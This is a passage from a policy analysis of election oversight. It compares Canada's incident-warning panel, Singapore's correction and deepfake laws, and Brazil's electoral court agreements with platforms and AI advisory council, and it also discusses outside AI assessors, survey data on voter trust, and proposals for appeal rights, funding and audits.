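Companies have also begun to let outside assessors in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including METR. They publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors have closer access than Bellizze had to Meta, and they have the technical skill that an electoral court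 lacks.

The companies chose these assessors, however, and decide what they may look at. An assessor invited to study dangerous capabilities has no duty to check whether an assistant treats candidates equally, and a voter who suspects bias cannot ask for an inspection. A delay of a few weeks matters little for a report on long-term safety, but during a campaign it can push the finding past polling day. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement. One of the breaches for which the Commission punished X concerned researchers' access, which X could have withdrawn lawfully under a voluntary scheme.

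## Dividing the work and checking the supervisor

Electoral courts cannot easily inspect a feed, most election commissions cannot order content removed, and companies do not answer to voters. Some countries therefore divide the work. This can give each job to people able to do it, but it also lets each institution assume that another is responsible.

### Canada's panel of five

In Canada, five senior civil servants decide during a campaign whether to warn the public of a threat to the election. They are the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials for foreign affairs, public safety and justice. The cabinet created the panel in 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Report on the assessment of the 2021 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, the minister responsible wanted to avoid gridlock in an emergency and promised a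 narrow scope and a very high threshold for issuing a warning.

The panel can make an announcement if one incident, or several together, threaten Canada's ability to have a free and fair election. It tells the prime minister and the other party leaders first, as the Government of Canada's *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* explains, but the five officials make the decision by consensus. Nathalie Drouin, a member in 2025, told MPs that the panel considers how widely a story has spread, whether anyone has already corrected it, and whether voters learned of the correction before voting (openparliament.ca).

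The panel has never made an announcement. According to testimony on openparliament.ca (2023), nothing met the threshold in 2019 or 2021, and the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025) reports the same for 2025. This could mean that the threats were minor or that the threshold is too high. The panel did use milder measures in 2025. It met eight times during the campaign and its aftermath, had officials hold five media briefings, and sent them to talk to parties and social media companies.

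At the briefing on 7 April, officials described a Chinese state operation on WeChat about Mark Carney, the Liberal prime minister. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Procedure and House Affairs* records a later dispute about it. Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP, said officials had called Carney a target even though the posts, which had an estimated one to three million views, mostly praised him. Drouin replied that the posts were a mixture of positive and negative. The wording mattered because most people would assume that a government "targeting" a candidate wants him to lose. Officials who worked for Carney's government could have protected themselves by publishing translations of the main posts.

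The panel was slower to speak publicly about Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate in Toronto. The Chinese authorities had offered a reward for his arrest. The panel knew early in the campaign about online attacks on Tay, but few people had seen them and officials feared spreading them. On 17 April it decided that the public should know, but officials waited for the next scheduled briefing, on 21 April. More than seven million Canadians voted in the advance polls, which were open from 18 to 21 April. The fear of amplifying an attack is a fair reason to stay silent, but not to wait four days after deciding to speak.

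A public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue had reviewed the panel three months before the vote. Hogue (2025), in *Recommendations to Better Protect Against Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Institutions*, called the arrangement "a very good initiative" that too few Canadians knew about. She suggested that the panel might need a milder option for interference that affects only one or a few seats, as the attacks on Tay did. She thought the five officials were suitable but warned that some voters would associate them with the government of the day, so she proposed adding a distinguished outsider after consulting the parties.

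Nobody can appeal the panel's decision to stay silent. The main check comes afterwards, when an independent reviewer examines how the panel performed. The Government of Canada (2025) published the panel's own account in October, five months after the election.

### Singapore's officials

In Singapore, officials have much stronger powers and are closer to the government. The Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the prime minister leads a party in the election. A 2024 law bans online election adverts that realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The returning officer, a civil servant, can order people and companies to remove these adverts, and a social media company that refuses can be fined up to S$1 million.

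An older law, from 2019, covers false statements of fact in general. Ministers can order a correction notice, which leaves the original post online, or have the post removed. During elections they hand these powers to senior civil servants.

The best-known order of the 2025 campaign enforced rules against election advertising by foreigners. On 25 April, eight days before the vote, the authorities had Meta block Facebook posts by two Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean. The governing party won 87 of the 97 seats, so the order is very unlikely to have changed who governs. The order did not involve deepfakes, so it did not test the ban on them. Abbas and colleagues mention a video of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, as an example of the synthetic content circulating before the vote. Lee died in 2015, so a ban on fakes of candidates would not cover him, whereas Brazil's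 ban covers the dead.

Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists have criticised the 2019 law for letting the government decide which claims about itself are false. For example, days before the 2020 election, a senior official standing in for the manpower minister ordered several news outlets and a university society to correct an opposition politician's claims about that ministry.

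The government replies that anyone who receives an order can go to court. But they must first ask the minister to change it, and comply in the meantime. When parliament debated the law, ministers said a hearing could take place within about nine days, which is as long as the 2025 campaign. One opposition party challenged orders from December 2019 and partly succeeded in October 2021, after the 2020 election.

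### Brazil's agreements and expert council

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) keeps the power to order removals but has brought in many partners. On 23 July 2026 it signed agreements with Google, TikTok, Telegram, LinkedIn and the video app Kwai. TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reports that the court's president, Kássio Nunes Marques, wanted a clear division of responsibilities with the companies.

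The agreements make that division less clear. Under the TSE (2026) agreement with Google, the court forwards reports of suspected disinformation to Google, which reviews them under its own policies. The TSE (2026) agreement with TikTok is similar, but TikTok also checks for breaches of the law. Both agreements keep these alerts separate from court orders, but a company might still hesitate to reject an alert from a court that can fine it. The person whose post is deleted then has no court order to appeal, and if the post stays up, the court and the company can each say that they did their part. Either side can leave the agreement at any time. The court has to publish the text of each agreement, and it should also publish the alerts and their results.

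On 3 August the TSE signed an agreement on good practice in the use of AI with the Attorney General's Office, whose lawyers represent the federal government (TSE 2026). These lawyers have a legitimate interest in stopping fakes such as false notices about state benefits. But President Lula was a candidate, and a fake about the government's record is often also an attack on him. The court should treat these lawyers' reports as it would complaints from a campaign. Prosecutors made a separate agreement with a research institute in Rio to monitor AI tools and online election disinformation (MPF 2026), so at least three public bodies had some role in watching for the same fakes.

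The next day, the TSE (2026) created an advisory council with members from ten fields. One seat is for a specialist in technology and AI, and others are for experts in subjects such as public health, diplomacy, budgets and organised crime. The court's president chooses all the members, who must keep sensitive information confidential. The council can propose measures and gives formal opinions on questions the president sends it.

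The council's monthly schedule allowed about three ordinary meetings before the run-off, too few to help with urgent cases. The court most needed technical advice in the Meta case. A short list of independent engineers whom any judge could consult, and whose reports both campaigns could read, would have been more useful than a council of ten.

| | Who decides | Who advises | Who can appeal | Where responsibility gets lost |
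|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's warnings | Five senior civil servants | Intelligence, police and foreign affairs officials | Nobody | An incident can be serious but fall below the threshold |
| Singapore's corrections | Ministers, or civil servants during elections | Their own ministries | The recipient, to the minister and then the High Court | Ministers can say that civil servants decided, but those officials work for them |
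| Brazil's removal orders | A judge, then the full court | The parties' lawyers and electoral prosecutors | The person who posted the content, or the company | The court also wrote the rules |
| Brazil's alerts to companies | The company | The court | Nobody, outside the company's own procedures | The court and the company can each point to the other |

### Whom voters trust

Voters' confidence in those who run elections depends partly on who won. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 11,818 adults in mid-November 2020 and 9,609 in mid-November 2024 whether that month's elections had been run well. The table shows the share of each candidate's voters who said yes.

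| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump's voters | 21% | 93% |
| Joe Biden's or Kamala Harris's voters | 94% | 84% |

Democratic voters were only 10 points less confident when their candidate lost, while Republican voters were 72 points less confident, so losing does not explain the whole pattern. The obvious difference is that Harris conceded and Trump said the election had been stolen. A supervisor that removes a losing candidate's posts should therefore expect trouble if that candidate blames it for the defeat, even if every order was correct.

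Support for policing false information also differs by party. In June 2023 Pew asked 5,115 Americans whether the government should restrict false information online even if this limited people's freedom to publish or read it. Overall, 55% said yes, including 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. More people (65%) wanted technology companies to do it, but the gap between the parties was about as wide, with 81% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans in favor. The question covered all false information, so support for restricting political claims may be lower.

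The Knight Foundation and Gallup ran surveys of about 1,500 Americans each in late 2019 and early 2020. Made to choose, 55% of respondents preferred companies to set the rules and 44% preferred the government. About eight in ten liked the idea of independent oversight boards, though it is easier to support a board before its members are named. Neither Pew nor Knight offered courts as an option, so these surveys cannot show whether voters would prefer Brazil's approach.

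Opinion is also divided outside the US. In autumn 2024, researchers from Munich and Oxford asked about 13,500 people in ten countries who should be mainly responsible for keeping social media safe. Nearly equal shares chose companies, governments and users.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A body with power over political speech should publish its reasons while voters can still use them. In August the TSE explained in the football video case that criticism expresses an opinion or a rhetorical association, while an accusation describes specific, checkable conduct and so needs some basis in fact. A campaign's lawyers can test their next advert against that distinction, and cite it if the court treats the other side more leniently. Published reasons make inconsistency easier to detect, although nobody has shown that judges who publish them make fewer mistakes.

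Abbas and colleagues found that 68 of the 97 laws and policies that let someone determine whether a claim is true (70%) expressly allow an appeal or judicial review, compared with 40% of those without that power. They warn that a right of appeal proves little by itself, because its value also depends on independent judges and workable remedies. During a campaign, it depends on speed as well. If an order lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within 48 hours, the supervisor would be under pressure to act quickly instead of the speaker.

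The Latin American evidence favours professional members over party nominees, but someone still has to choose the professionals. Cross-party appointment stops the government from choosing them alone, but it can fail if everyone has a veto. In March 2025 Canada's panel asked the party leaders in the House of Commons and the leaders in the Senate to approve an outside member. It needed unanimous agreement and did not get it. If ten leaders each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten agree 35% of the time, while at least seven agree 99% of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority that includes the largest opposition party would prevent most one-sided appointments without letting a single small party block an appointment.

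Mexico's budget cuts are the best evidence that a supervisor's funding needs protection. Monitoring is especially vulnerable to cuts because it is often a temporary addition to another job. Hogue found that the team monitoring Canadian social media for foreign disinformation during elections was part of the foreign ministry, and that this work took the team away from international affairs. The government gave the team another C$5.95 million, starting in 2024–25, but a later government could withdraw it. A budget fixed for a full electoral cycle would be safer.

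An outside audit that counted errors by party would do the most to answer accusations of bias. None of the three countries has one. It would need more cases than people might expect. Suppose auditors check 100 decisions about each of two parties and find 5 mistakes against one and 12 against the other. Even if officials treated the parties equally, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. With 400 decisions per party and the same error rates, it would appear less than one time in a thousand. A small country might have to combine decisions from several elections before an audit could distinguish bias from chance.

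Powers that expire are easier to justify than permanent ones. Singapore's deepfake ban applies only from the formal calling of an election until the polls close. Abbas and colleagues found that expiry dates were rare except in emergency measures against Covid-19, many of which did end on schedule. This is encouraging, but elections recur, so the reason for keeping these powers does not go away as it does when a pandemic ends. Someone other than the body that holds the power also has to decide whether to renew it. Brazil's expert council ends on 31 December 2026 unless the court's president, whom it advises, extends it.

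### Proposals for a new body

The fact-checking charity Full Fact calls the UK an outlier because it has no published procedure like Canada's for false information during elections. A British panel could warn voters within hours, and it could not censor anyone because it would only publish information. The strongest objection is that a warning about a fake helps the candidate the fake attacks, so officials who work for the government would be intervening in a campaign. The Government of Canada's *Findings and recommendations*, which reviewed the 2019 election, reports that some critics thought any announcement would do more harm than good. Others wanted former judges or politicians on the panel, or a seat for Elections Canada, the body that runs the vote. Former judges would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would depend on the same officials for information.

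Hogue proposed that Canada consider a permanent body to monitor public online content for false information that could affect the country's democracy, and to share its findings with intelligence agencies, researchers and possibly social media companies. The head of Britain's Electoral Commission wants a similar national system. The main danger is that a state body set up to find foreign propaganda would routinely read citizens' political posts. Hogue wanted a law protecting privacy first and ruled out monitoring all social media, but officials often cannot tell whether a post is foreign until they have investigated its author.

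In 2020 a House of Lords committee proposed a joint body to regulate British political advertising, with experts from the advertising regulator, the Electoral Commission, Ofcom and the statistics authority. It would have enforced a code against "fundamentally inaccurate" adverts during campaigns. The four regulators have most of the necessary skills between them. But a statistician who rules against a party's figures during a campaign may, weeks later, have to publish official figures that the same party uses in government, and a party that felt wronged could attack all four regulators at once.

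Heinmaa and Schaible (2025), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, prefer to strengthen existing bodies. Drawing on seven countries, including Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, they recommend that governments, companies, researchers and civil society agree on shared standards, and that donors help oversight bodies build the capacity to apply them. This avoids creating another institution that a government could capture. However, broad agreement takes years and tends to produce general principles, so one named person would still need the authority to act the same night if a fake appeared on the eve of an election.
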